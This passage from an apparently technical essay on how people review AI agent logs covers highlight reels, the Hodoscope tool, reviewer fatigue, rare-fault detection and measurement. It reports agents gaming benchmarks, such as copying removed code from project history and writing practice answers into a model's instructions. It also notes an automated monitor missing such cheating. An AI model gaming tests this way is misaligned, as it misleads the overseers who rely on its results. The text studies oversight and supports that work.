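Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes action a in situation s and then plays as usual. If Pac-Man is next to a ghost, and the agent expects another 900 points if it turns left and 100 if it turns right, the importance of the situation is 800. In an empty corridor, where the estimates might be 850 and 840, the importance is 10.

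The algorithm goes through 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 consecutive game states. When it finds a more important moment, that clip replaces the least important of the five.

In the first experiment, 40 people compared reels of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in its games. Someone who reviews a long run from step 1 until time runs out sees a similarly unrepresentative part of it.

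The most important moments can also be nearly identical, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir therefore tested a second version, in which a new clip can replace only the clip it most resembles. In an experiment with 48 people, this helped participants choose between the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Researchers still compare newer methods with highlight reels, including the written descriptions of agents' behaviour in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

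Participants' confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, when they compared the middle agent with the best one, they chose more accurately with highlights than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short reel may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

A reel helps people judge how well an agent generally plays, not whether one run is right. The formula also needs numerical estimates that a language-model agent doesn't normally produce, so a designer would have to get them from another model. Amir and Amir also point out that a poor agent may not recognize which situations are important. If the museum agent expected to do equally well with Friday and Saturday, the importance of that choice would be zero, and the reel would omit the click.

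### Comparing runs with one another

The tool in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, for example when two models attempt the same tasks. This avoids having to define importance in advance.

A language model first describes each action in about twenty words, leaving out file names and other details. The tool then arranges the descriptions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. For each point p on the map, it calculates how much more common the actions of group g are than those of the other groups:

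Δ(p) = f(p) − (average density of the other groups at p),

where f(p) is the density of group g's actions at that point. Areas where Δ is positive appear in red, and the reviewer can click on a point there to read the original action. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favours actions from red areas and avoids showing many similar ones in a row.

Hodoscope revealed a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed from a software project. A red area for the model MiniMax-M2.5 contained many searches of the project's history, from which the model had been copying the original code. After the organizers removed the history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

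Zhong and colleagues measured how much reading the tool saves by calculating how far down the list the first clear case of cheating appeared. They used three collections of coding runs, from Commit0, ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench. An agent can pass ImpossibleBench's tasks only by cheating, and in the SWE-bench runs a model had also searched the project history for solutions.

| Runs | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
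|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1st action | 1st | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench | 4th | 62nd | 91st |
| SWE-bench | 3rd | 4th | 29th |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where 1.1% of actions were cheating. In the other two cases, a list that favoured each model's most common kinds of action worked almost as well. Fixed rules for recognizing cheating determined these list positions, and the researchers did the case studies themselves. Other reviewers might read the fourth action on the list and see nothing wrong with it.

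The method needs many runs and a suitable comparison group. If every model cheats in the same way, no area of the map stands out, and a fault that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. Removing details also hides some errors. On a map of museum runs, "select a date in a calendar" would fit both the mistaken click on Friday and a correct click on Saturday. Guessing a missing price would be easier to find if one version of the agent did it more often than another.

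### Actions never taken and failures nobody expected

A filter can only select from the steps the agent took. The museum agent never asked whether the family lived nearby, so the log has no such step to show. If a coding agent never ran its tests, a selection of its most important commands may still look reasonable.

HANSEL can reveal that an answer has no evidence at all. In one run, an agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia and wrote that it was "answering using domain knowledge". It had not found the answer on any page, so HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show. Partly missing evidence is harder to notice. In the run about museum prices, the reviewer would see the ticket page and the FAQ, which looks like a normal amount of evidence for such a simple question.

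A display could show such gaps by starting from the request instead of the run. It could reserve a space for the day, the adult price, the youth price and the residents' discount, and fill each with any evidence found in the log, which would leave the space for the youth price empty. But this works only for requirements that somebody has thought of, and a designer who doesn't know about the residents' discount won't reserve a space for it.

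Automatic checks can also miss unexpected failures. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the project history for a solution, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after receiving a report about the trick. In another test, they gave six examples found with Hodoscope to models that look for cheating. Two older models improved, but a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse, with its hit rate falling from 86% to 58% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks.

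As with summaries, a team can look for unexpected failures by reading a random sample of the steps the filter removed. Suppose it reads 100 such steps from many runs and finds nothing important. The true share of important steps among those removed could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If the filter removes 750 steps from a run of 1,000, it could be removing about 22 important ones, so although the sample can expose a bad filter, it can't show that a particular run is sound.

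## Order, fatigue and rare errors in a long session

Reading 100 discarded steps to check a filter is monotonous, and a reviewer may read the hundredth less carefully than the first. The same can happen when someone reads a long log or judges many runs in a row. The display stays the same, but the reviewer gets tired, speeds up or stops expecting to find anything.

### The first file and the last

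Most code review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. To find out whether this order matters, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues had 106 developers review a change to five short files (*First Come First Served*, 2022). The first and last files each contained a defect, which the researchers had not mentioned. One defect denied some customers a 10% discount, and the other doubled the shipping cost for customers in Britain. About half of the developers saw these two files in swapped positions.

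| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the missing discount was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they may have spent less time looking for the later defect. Almost three quarters of participants didn't think the file's position had affected whether they found the missing discount.

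Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar effect in 330,343 real code changes. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.02.

This measure is crude because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in the developers' notes, and it counts more than half of all files as faulty. Alphabetical order also tends to put some kinds of files, such as tests, near the end. The experiment is therefore better evidence that position affects what reviewers notice. Still, the larger study gives no reason to expect a big effect on the quality of finished software.

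An agent's log also has a fixed order. If attention fades towards the end, a reviewer of the museum run is more likely to miss the guessed price in step 11 than the wrong day in step 6. Steps are harder to shuffle than files because each depends on the ones before it, but a reviewer could go through the log once in order, then recheck the last few steps after a pause.

### One rating for a whole run

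Reviewers often rate a run only once, from memory, after finishing it. The best-known research on such ratings concerns colonoscopy. In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, 154 patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Their overall judgements depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, a pattern known as the *peak-end rule*. The procedures lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, but their length made almost no difference to the judgements, an effect psychologists call *duration neglect*.

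Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later tested the rule in a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the camera resting in the bowel for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure slightly less unpleasant than the others did (4.4 versus 4.9 on a ten-point scale).

A simple version of the rule predicts that the overall rating will be the average of the worst moment and the last one. Suppose a reviewer goes through two agent runs in six chunks each and finds problems of the following severity, from 0 (none) to 10:

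| | Severity in each chunk | Average of all chunks | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1, 8, 6, 6, 5, 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Run B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.2 | 8 |

If Run A has serious problems in four early chunks and Run B has them in only one late chunk, the peak-end rule predicts that the reviewer will remember Run B as worse. That judgment is sometimes fair, since the agent may have corrected its early mistakes and had no time to correct a late one. But many runs end with a fluent, confident self-report, which could make the reviewer too lenient about everything before it. Duration neglect would also lead the reviewer to rate an agent that wandered for three hours about the same as one that wandered for twenty minutes.

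These predictions are speculative, because remembering pain is different from judging somebody's work. A team can avoid the problem anyway by having reviewers rate each chunk as they finish it and deciding in advance how to combine the ratings.

### Two hours watching a clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals during long watches. His participants watched a pointer that moved round a dial in equal jumps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance then stayed roughly level for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this loss of performance over time the *vigilance decrement*.

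Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Some think that continuous watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource, while others think that it is too dull to hold people's attention. It is also unclear how much sensitivity people lose, because they may only become less willing to report a signal. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek pointed out that lost sensitivity is hard to distinguish from this reluctance in many modern experiments. When participants give almost no false alarms, a stricter response bias lowers the hit rate but can't visibly lower the false-alarm rate, so the standard calculation shows a loss of sensitivity even if only the bias has changed.

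A reminder that faults are likely might help reviewers who have become too reluctant to say "faulty", but those who no longer notice the faults need a rest or a different task.

Mackworth's task resembles live monitoring, in which a wrong click may be visible for only a moment. Reviewing a run afterwards is more like reading an X-ray. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Someone reading a log can also look at a suspicious line for as long as necessary, but can still miss an error in a line that doesn't seem suspicious.

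### The second recording is already worse

*How many capsule endoscopy cases can be read before accuracy is affected?* (Beg, Card and colleagues, 2018) tested how fatigue affects people reading recordings from capsule cameras. Sixteen experienced readers and 16 novices each read six recordings in a row, in random order. The experienced readers detected 48.3% of the lesions on average, and their accuracy fell after the first recording and then stayed level. The novices detected 21.3%, but their accuracy did not decline significantly and may have improved with practice.

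Readers also spent about 25% less time on the sixth recording than on the first. They could choose the playback speed, and faster playback was associated with lower accuracy. The experienced readers may have started with special care and then settled into a quicker routine, since an early drop followed by a plateau doesn't look like tiredness that builds up over hours. Neither their own fatigue ratings nor a reaction-time test predicted their accuracy.

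*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) found a more gradual decline in everyday hospital work. The study covered 5,191 CT scans of the bowel, read by seven radiologists. A radiologist's first scan of the day led to a confirmed polyp or cancer in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the fifth scan or later. About 90% of the findings that doctors followed up were right, however late in the day the radiologist had reported them. If the radiologists had only become stricter about what they reported, they would have reported the clearest cases and been right more often, so these figures suggest that they overlooked polyps altogether.

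The study was observational, and urgent cases may have been read first, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. Radiologists also spent less time on later scans at one hospital but not at the other. In a smaller study described in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, 40 radiologists and trainees judged the same 60 bone images before any clinical work and again after a day of it. Their accuracy was at least 4% lower the second time.

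### "I'm not reading all of that"

The closest evidence from agent review comes from *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of four software engineers. Each engineer had the coding agent Cline write a script to find a certain spreadsheet and copy data from it. All four were attentive during planning, and three checked the files in the folder before starting. Two looked away from the laptop while the agent worked. Another looked at the output and said they weren't reading all of it, a comment that became the paper's title.

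At the end, the engineers checked whether the script had produced the right spreadsheet but paid little attention to the script's code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions it contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

This was a single short task, so it provides little evidence about fatigue. The text also grew longer as the agent worked, and the engineers may have skimmed it because there was too much to read. For a script that someone will use once, checking the output may be sensible. But if reviewers generally concentrate on the plan, an error made while carrying it out, such as the click on Friday, gets much less attention than the decision to use the museum's official website.

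### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target or, for agent runs, the share of runs that are faulty.

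Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern among experts. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of all cases then had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer. These are the error rates:

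| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a stricter response bias in the clinic. Misses rose more than the fall in false alarms would suggest, so the radiologists may also have lost some sensitivity. Prevalence was not the only difference between the settings, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because people should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real.

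Even if faulty runs are fairly common, each kind of fault may be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches agents misreading dates could still miss a rarer fault, such as an agent sending a private file to a stranger.

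The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the lesions were fairly easy to find. In easy searches, people sometimes say "nothing there" too quickly and notice the mistake at once. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, write that letting people correct their last answer can eliminate such errors but doesn't solve the problem in difficult searches.

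Boredom may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses. The researchers controlled prevalence but not when people's minds wandered, so the evidence that mind wandering causes misses is weaker than the evidence that low prevalence does. If mind wandering does cause them, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may partly have the same origin.

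### Two faulty runs in 200

Suppose a reviewer has to judge 200 agent runs, two of which are faulty. If the two are in random positions, the reviewer will see 66 sound runs on average before reaching the first faulty one. There is a 25% chance that the first 100 runs contain no fault. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring how well a reviewer catches faulty runs.

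The error rates for breast X-rays show what rarity could do to the result. They are only an illustration, since nobody knows the equivalent rates for agent runs. The last column shows how the same reviewer would do on these 200 runs with the error rates from the laboratory session:

| | Clinic error rates | Laboratory error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs caught, on average | 1.4 of 2 | 1.8 of 2 |
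| Chance of catching both | 49% | 77% |
| Sound runs flagged | 40 of 198 | 53 of 198 |
| Share of flagged runs that are faulty | 3% | 3% |

With the clinic's error rates, the reviewer misses at least one of the two faulty runs about half the time (1 − 0.7² = 51%). With the laboratory rates, the reviewer catches more faults but raises 13 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed fault would do and how long it takes to recheck a flagged run. With either set of rates, about 97% of the flagged runs are sound, and whoever investigates them may soon stop taking the flags seriously.

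Many agents fail much more often than this, so the effect should matter less for them, but it will matter more as agents become more reliable. It may already matter for permission prompts, since almost all of them are harmless. When Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, the rarity of such commands may have contributed as much as approval fatigue.

### Breaks and shorter sessions

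Researchers in laboratories and hospitals have tested several remedies for fatigue and the rarity of errors, but apparently none of the remedies discussed here has been tested on people reviewing agent runs. The classic evidence for breaks comes from Mackworth, whose participants' performance no longer declined when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

Obaro and colleagues recommend that radiologists read no more than four bowel scans without a break. They suggest about eight in a four-hour session, with half an hour's rest in the middle. They didn't compare sessions with and without a break, so their data don't show that a break restores performance. In their model, each successive scan lowers the odds of detecting a polyp by 7%. If workload causes this decline, two radiologists reading four scans each would find about 13% more polyps than one radiologist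 reading all eight.

In the capsule study, accuracy fell after one recording, which suggests that a break after four might come too late. Lei and colleagues recommend protected time for reading colon capsule recordings, with at least 45 to 65 minutes for the first reader and 25 to 35 minutes for a second person to validate the result. That would at least discourage rushing, but it is advice rather than an experimental finding.

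*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes rotating the people who supervise agents and training them to recognize signs of fatigue. Rotation seems safer. If how tired reviewers feel doesn't predict their accuracy, as in the capsule study, they can't use that feeling to decide when to stop. A fixed limit on the number of runs per session doesn't depend on how tired they feel.

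### Planting faults on purpose

Airports use software to add images of guns or explosives to the X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards that these were tests. A team reviewing agent runs could similarly mix in runs with known faults. Reviewers would then see faults more often, and the team could check whether they were still paying attention.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether added trials help people find rare targets. In the study, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the ordinary displays. The scattered displays all contained a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to better sensitivity.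 With so few false alarms, a change in response bias (how readily people call something a target) would be hard to see, but eye tracking in a later experiment supported their interpretation. The planted targets drew people's eyes towards items with similar features, and the researchers found no change in response bias.

Planting errors may mainly help reviewers catch the kinds of errors that are planted. When students looked for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Similarly, if a team plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may become very good at catching wrong dates without getting better at noticing tests that never ran.

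*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes other experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve rare-target search. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. However, Chen and Howe report that sensitivity improved in later studies of baggage and cervical cancer screening, so the result seems to depend on the task.

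Planting faults also costs time. If N runs contain f faulty ones, the number of faulty runs a team must add to reach a prevalence p is

(pN − f) / (1 − p).

If two of 200 runs contain faults, the team must plant 20 faulty runs to raise the share of faulty runs to 10%. Raising it to 50% takes 196, which almost doubles the number of runs to review. The team must also know exactly what is wrong with each planted run and keep it out of the real results.

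Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at and splitting each image into two halves shown separately. Smaller chunks may therefore do little to help a reviewer who doesn't expect to find anything.

### Shuffled orders and second readers

Shuffling the runs prevents the same kind of run from always coming last, though it doesn't make a tired reviewer more attentive. It is more useful with two reviewers, because they can go through the material in different orders. Suppose each has a 61% chance of finding a defect in the first file and a 36% chance in the last, as with the missing discount, and that their misses are independent. If the defect comes last for both, at least one of them finds it 59% of the time. If one reviewer reads in reverse order, this rises to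 75% without any extra work.

Two reviewers tend to miss the same things. If each independently misses 30% of faulty runs, both will miss 9% of them (0.3²). But if the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one missed, both will miss 24%. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher added little for this reason. Becker and colleagues mention another in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect.

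Second readers look more useful in *Evaluation of Performance in Colon Capsule Endoscopy Reading by Endoscopy Nurses*, a study of colon capsule recordings. Two novice physicians together detected 87.5% of small polyps, while a novice physician and a trained expert nurse together detected all of them. However, counting a polyp as found if either reader reports it cannot lower the detection rate, and it combines both readers' false alarms. The breast screening service in Victoria, Australia, limits false alarms by asking a third radiologist to decide when the first two disagree.

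Chen and Howe compared this procedure with planting targets, keeping the workload about the same. In the first condition, pairs of students looked for targets that appeared in 4% of images, and a reviewer settled their disagreements. In the second, only one student looked at each real image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images with known targets until 44% of all images contained one. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting targets increased both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore don't recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial observers.

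For agent runs, the two reviewers could also do different jobs. If both read the self-report and then skim the log, they will probably both accept the museum agent's answer. If one instead looks up Saturday's prices without reading the run, that reviewer will find $76 and know something is wrong.

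## How to measure the effect of presentation

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how well HANSEL, the tool that shows reviewers the pages behind an agent's answer, had helped them identify problems. HANSEL averaged 4.00 out of 5, compared with 2.57 for a chat window with source links. But participants corrected only two more of the agent's wrong answers with HANSEL than with the chat window. A designer who read only the ratings would expect a much larger improvement.

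### From two rates to sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory turns the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and a measure of response bias, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of faulty runs and 16% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A reviewer who flags 98% of faulty runs and 50% of sound ones has almost the same d′, 2.05, but a c of −1.03. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer is guessing, and a negative c means that the reviewer readily flags runs as faulty.

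To apply the formulas to HANSEL, one can count a correct submission as a hit when the agent was wrong, and an incorrect submission as a false alarm when the agent was right:

| | Chat window with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| False-alarm rate | 10.7% (3 of 28) | 3.6% (1 of 28) |
| d′ | 1.51 | 2.27 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.67 |

About three quarters of the rise in d′ from 1.5 to 2.3 comes from the difference between three false alarms and one. A second false alarm with HANSEL would have lowered its d′ to 1.93, and with no false alarms its d′ would have been infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common remedy, adding a half to each count and one to each total. This gives a d′ of 1.43 for the chat window and 2.08 for HANSEL. Even if all the judgements were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for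 the uncorrected difference would run from −0.5 to 2.0.

These values are also approximate because a hit required participants to correct the answer as well as notice the error. In one task, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A participant who noticed this but then picked the wrong apartment in Detroit was counted as missing the error. Anyone who ignored the agent and solved the task from scratch was counted as catching it. HANSEL lets people change the search on the page itself, so it may have helped them correct answers they already knew were wrong. A cleaner study would have participants say separately whether the answer is wrong, where the agent went wrong and what the right answer is.

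Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is simpler than calculating d′, but it can rank two reviewers differently. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested automatic checkers on agent runs with planted faults and on clean versions of the same runs. One checker flagged 74% of the faulty runs and 7% of the clean ones, and a second flagged 84% and 13%. The second scores higher by subtraction (71 points to 67), but both have a d′ of 2.12, and the second just has a lower threshold for flagging a run (a c of 0.07, compared with 0.42).

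Which bias is better depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best policy is to flag an item when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. If only mistakes have costs,

β* = (share of sound items / share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

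If 10% of runs are faulty and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 9 × 1/9 = 1, so c is 0. If a miss is even worse than that, a display that makes reviewers more suspicious may be an improvement even if it doesn't help them see anything new.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether reviewers' suspicion changed or their sensitivity did. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence stayed the same, but the recommending assistant's account of how it had checked its work became more detailed. Accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with a detailed one. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation either way, but the share of good ones they wrongly flagged rose from 39% to 60%. They had become more suspicious (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59),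 while their sensitivity changed little (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66).

The d′ of 2.66 isn't very informative, because the models caught every error in that condition, so the correction for perfect scores determined the result. With about 285 faulty recommendations, the corrected hit rate is 99.8%. A perfect score on 57 would have given 99.1% and a d′ of about 2.1. The experiment shows that detailed accounts made the models more suspicious, but the errors were too easy to show whether sensitivity changed. People might also react differently. In Benk and Miller's experiment, AI recommendations lowered people's c by 0.19 to 0.34, but a lower c there meant readiness to find a theme, not suspicion.

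### How many judgements are enough

Suppose that the overall accuracies in the HANSEL study, 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with the chat window, are the true rates. The number of independent judgements needed for each display is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 520 judgements per display.

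The study had 56 submissions per display, which gives only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so it is unsurprising that Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference. HANSEL would have had to raise accuracy to about 94% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct submission were about twice as high with HANSEL, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly half as high to more than seven times as high.

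The 56 judgements also came from only 14 people, who made four each. A careful person will probably do well on all four, so the fourth judgement adds less new information than a judgement by somebody else. If any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then m judgements are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, four judgements are worth about three. If a different group used each display, each group would have to make 676 judgements instead of 520, which takes 169 people.

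Having each person make several judgements is an advantage if everyone uses both displays, as in the HANSEL study, because comparing each person's results on the two displays removes differences in general ability. With the same correlation, about 470 judgements per display are enough, or 117 people making four with each, provided the benefit of one display over the other is about the same for everyone.

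The tasks repeat as well. If 117 people judged the same eight answers, the result would be precise for those eight but might not hold for a ninth. Zhang and colleagues model participants, but not tasks, as a sample from a larger population. To draw conclusions about agent runs in general, researchers also need many different runs.

### Looking up facts and finding faults

Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result when they tested AgentGUI with only eight people. Participants answered questions faster with AgentGUI than with an existing dashboard (90 against 145 seconds per question) and more accurately (93% against 80%). Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and the same number about a different run in the dashboard. Half started with AgentGUI.

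Zhao and colleagues calculated one average per person for each interface and compared the two. This avoids treating a person's answers as independent. If the interfaces were equally good, each person's difference could just as easily have gone the other way. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of directions. Six of these give an average time difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023. The accuracy result depends partly on one person who scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

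These participants were looking up facts, though, and the researchers had told them where to look. On the museum run, a reviewer who is asked "Which day did the agent select?" can go straight to Friday, but one who is asked "Is the answer right?" has to think of checking the day and decide when to stop looking.

One run in the AgentGUI study shows how large this difference can be. An agent had to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. It broke the rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, and the model then scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the test. A reviewer who was asked for the practice score could find it in seconds without suspecting that the agent had cheated. An interface that makes facts easy to find still helps a reviewer who is already suspicious, but the study doesn't show whether AgentGUI helps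 people become suspicious.

### Planted errors and natural ones

To calculate hit rates, researchers need to know which runs are faulty. Planting the errors is the easiest way to be sure. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version of the same episode, covering 13 families of fault. Pairs like these prevent a problem with the HANSEL figures, where the hits and false alarms came from different tasks. If the four tasks with wrong answers happened to be harder, d′ also reflects that difference in difficulty.

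Because the researchers planted the fault, they also know exactly where it is and can check whether a summary or filter has removed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between having access to a warning sign and noticing it. A reviewer whose display omits the calendar has no access to the sign, while one who overlooks Friday in the screenshot has access but doesn't notice it.

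But a planted error can leave contradictions that reveal it. If a researcher changes Saturday to Friday in step 6 of a correct museum run and leaves the Saturday prices in the later steps, a reviewer may notice the contradiction instead of the wrong day. It is safer to change the step and let the agent continue from there. Even then, the researcher chooses the kind of error and may leave out kinds that nobody has thought of.

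Natural errors avoid this bias, but they need careful labelling, and annotators may miss errors in runs they leave unlabelled. Faulty and sound runs may also differ in other ways. If faulty runs tend to be longer, reviewers can do better than chance by distrusting long runs. One reasonable approach is to use matched pairs with planted errors to measure a display's effect, then check whether the effect holds for natural errors.

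### Collections of labelled runs

Researchers can start from several existing collections of agent runs with labelled errors. The best known is *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which was built from 148 runs on research questions and software repairs. Four annotators with experience in software engineering marked 841 errors. Labelling and checking each run took almost two hours in total, and the checks changed the labels on about 5% of the steps they covered.

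TRAIL has some drawbacks for a study of human reviewers. Only four of the 148 runs contain no errors, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for whole runs well. A study could instead ask reviewers to judge single steps, about 71% of which are free of errors. Some of the errors are also artificial, because the researchers gave the coding agent extra restrictions to provoke them. About 42% of the errors are formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and many of these may not affect the result. The annotators also did not check facts outside the run, so they could have missed an error like the wrong museum price if the run looked consistent.

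The position of the error in a run also matters. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the error reviewers must find is on average about halfway through TRAIL's research runs but only a quarter of the way through its coding runs. A tired reviewer who stops halfway through a coding run would often have read past the error already, so measuring fatigue on coding runs would understate its harm.

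Recent results on TRAIL come from software rather than people. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues reported that their checker, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, located 73% of the faulty steps in research runs and 43% in coding runs. It identified both the step and the type of error in 44% of cases in research runs and 10% in coding runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, May 2026) reported 82% and 86% for locating errors, but these figures are the share of flagged steps that were actually faulty, so they don't count the errors the checker missed. An average run has 5.7 errors, so a reviewer who flagged one step correctly and then stopped would score 100% on the May measure and about 18% on the October one. A study of people should report both measures.

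Newer collections may suit such a study better:

- Traverse, from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), has 885 failed runs and 538 correct ones. The failures occurred naturally, and people verified the first mistake in each.
- Who&When Pro, which *CatchBench* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 runs with planted errors.
- The runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) are long, with medians between 51 and 257.5 steps depending on the source. The median distance from the original error to the end ranges from 24 to 186 steps, which is useful for testing where to cut a run.
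- TELBench, from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), has 1,000 faulty runs in which the record itself proves the error. Each also contains enough harmless searches and failed attempts to make the error hard to guess.

### Doing the task again and running out of time

Some reviewers check an answer by doing the task themselves. Participants went to their own browser first, without using the agent's steps, in about a quarter of the tasks they completed correctly with the chat window and in none of those they completed correctly with HANSEL. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the same habit made the results for their two displays similar, because a person who looks up the answer themselves can get it right whatever the display shows.

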